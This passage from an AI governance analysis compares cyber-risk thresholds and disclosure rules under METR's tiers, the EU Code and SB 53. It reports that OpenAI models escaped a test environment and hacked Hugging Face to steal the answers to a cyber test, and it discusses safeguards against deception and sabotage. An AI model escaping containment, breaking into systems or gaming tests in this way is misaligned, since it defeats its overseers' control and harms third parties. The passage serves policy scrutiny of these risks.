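OpenAI promised the first trigger in 2023 and later dropped it. The others cover gains that would not show up in a measure of training compute. Together they would also cover a model that became more dangerous because someone gave it internet access.

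In the August 2025 version, METR had a single cyber tier. A model reaches it if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This is much easier to test than the companies' own wording:

| Framework | Cyber level | What a tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| METR's example, August 2025 | Solves eight-hour expert challenges half the time | The success rate, and how long experts take |
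| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating them | Which bottlenecks matter, and whether test results carry over to real targets |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | How many attackers would use the model, and how much damage they would do |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | No cyber threshold | – |

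Nobody has shown that serious damage begins at eight hours, the threshold for METR's tier, and a test of what a model does alone does not measure how much it helps attackers. The result also depends on the testing budget. The UK AI Security Institute's estimates for small and large token budgets fall on opposite sides of eight hours, although the institute may have used a different success rate from METR's. The threshold therefore needs a clear rule on elicitation.

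In November METR added a second tier at 40 hours, for attacks that last several days. Reaching the first tier now also serves as a warning about the second, which is five times as long, or about 2.3 doublings. A developer has roughly 19 months between the tiers if the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, and about nine months if it doubles every four.

In METR's example, the company would put some of the safeguards in place before it starts developing a model expected to reach the second tier. It would protect the model's weights against sophisticated state attackers and tell government cyber agencies what it expects the model to be able to do. There is no model to test at that point, so the company needs a forecast to do this in time. For internal use, it would set up isolated test environments and monitor all activity. OpenAI introduced similar controls for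 Astra nine months later.

### Who decides that an alarm has gone off?

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides. At Anthropic, the decision to withhold Mythos Preview appears to have been leadership's judgment, with no formal trigger. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal review by a member of the research organization GovAI, describes Google as the least specific. The reviewer thinks version 3.1 is an improvement overall but calls its new governance section "thin". Google doesn't name who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. It says only that it may involve outside parties "as needed", whereas Anthropic has said when it will seek outside review of its Risk Reports.

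The people who judge a warning may also want to release the model. The EU Code only partly addresses this conflict. A developer is presumed to meet the Code's rules on responsibility if, among other things, a board committee or similar independent body oversees risk and an executive who doesn't run research or products monitors it. But the executives who run research and products are still expected to manage the risk from day to day.

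Both sets of rules also cover what a company must disclose, and when:

| | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the framework | A changelog explaining how and why; the EU's AI Office gets the full text within five business days | The company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
| A new model | The AI Office gets all relevant test results and details of the safety margin, normally by release | The public gets a summary of the risk assessments by release |
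| Internal use | Part of the risk assessment, but the full report is due only at release | California's Office of Emergency Services gets a confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Cyber incidents | First report within five days for a serious breach involving the model | Report within 15 days, under a narrow definition |

A company can therefore loosen a threshold as long as it explains the change. Google may not have to explain a change to an alert threshold publicly, because its published framework doesn't include the scores behind its thresholds. The AI Office should be able to notice such a change from the test results and safety margin in Google's reports. Outsiders probably couldn't, since the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

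According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers weakened the state's bill on disclosure and penalties before passing it. They removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The first change matters more for early warning, because a model usually triggers a warning while only the company has access to it. Lawmakers also narrowed the incidents that companies must report, mostly to those that cause actual harm. A break-in that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would generally not count, unless the model had also deceived its developer to get around its controls.

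### Did OpenAI break its own rules in February?

The first public test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, followed a cyber classification. Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High for cyber capability, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by skipping safeguards its own framework required. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

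OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. OpenAI had concluded from proxy tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

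The system card contains some evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", although improvement doesn't mean that the model had reached a dangerous level. Apollo Research found strong sabotage skills, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, but low rates of covert behavior.

The weakest part of OpenAI's defense is that it used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule High out, but for autonomy it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability, while admitting it had no definitive test. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would have applied the safeguards.

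OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Only the California Attorney General's office can seek penalties under the law, and it wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

Since then, it has become harder to tell which promises are enforceable, because OpenAI and Anthropic now have separate documents for regulators. The GovAI reviewer thinks this separation was unnecessary. A company could argue that only its compliance document is legally binding and that its better-known policy is voluntary. On that reading, Anthropic's cyber tiers would be binding, but OpenAI's detailed promises about High and Critical could be left in the voluntary document. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both companies, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

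### The Hugging Face break-in

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cyber test. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that Calvin said the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the same about the models involved. A Critical finding would have required OpenAI to halt development.

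Johnston also saw that OpenAI could disagree, because the threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the models may not have used the most severe kind, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the attack fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson promised a technical report after a review that involved outside advisers. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The critics' reading was at least reasonable, but a single break-in is weaker evidence than the supervised attacks behind OpenAI's September finding. The delay shows why a rule for incidents would be useful. OpenAI could have committed in advance to treating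 any model that escapes a test environment through an unknown flaw as possibly Critical until tests show otherwise.

The incident also reopened the February argument. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnston asked why OpenAI's autonomy safeguards weren't in place.

State attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (August 4, 2026) that OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products posed an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states. They objected that OpenAI had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber work. Testers need to remove such filters to measure a model's full ability, so the better criticism is that the test environment wasn't secure enough for a model without them.

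California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in mid-November. California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also alleges the company made deceptive safety claims. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but they cover testing, when a warning system has to work, as well as release.

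Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to be stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. One expert told the magazine that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### Can outsiders see a warning in time?

An outside tester who gets a model shortly before release can confirm a company's finding but can hardly give early warning. The EU Code requires independent testing before release unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified tester after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the access testers should get, including to the model's reasoning and internal activity. The Code doesn't require the developer to let testers watch the model during training.

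Two recent arrangements could help outsiders check that a warning leads to action. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

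Assessors inside a company could learn of an alarm months before the public does, or notice that someone had moved a threshold after seeing a score. Their value for cyber depends on whether they can see those scores. Irregular, which ran many of the outside cyber tests on OpenAI's models, isn't among the four. Even assessors who can publish can't stop a release, so they need a regulator or a board that will act on what they find.

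The European Commission could be that regulator. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

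The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, after each had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. The Commission's own guidelines, which METR quotes, suggest otherwise, because they define a model's lifecycle as starting with its main pretraining run. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could punish a developer for releasing a dangerous model but might be unable to act on a warning during testing.
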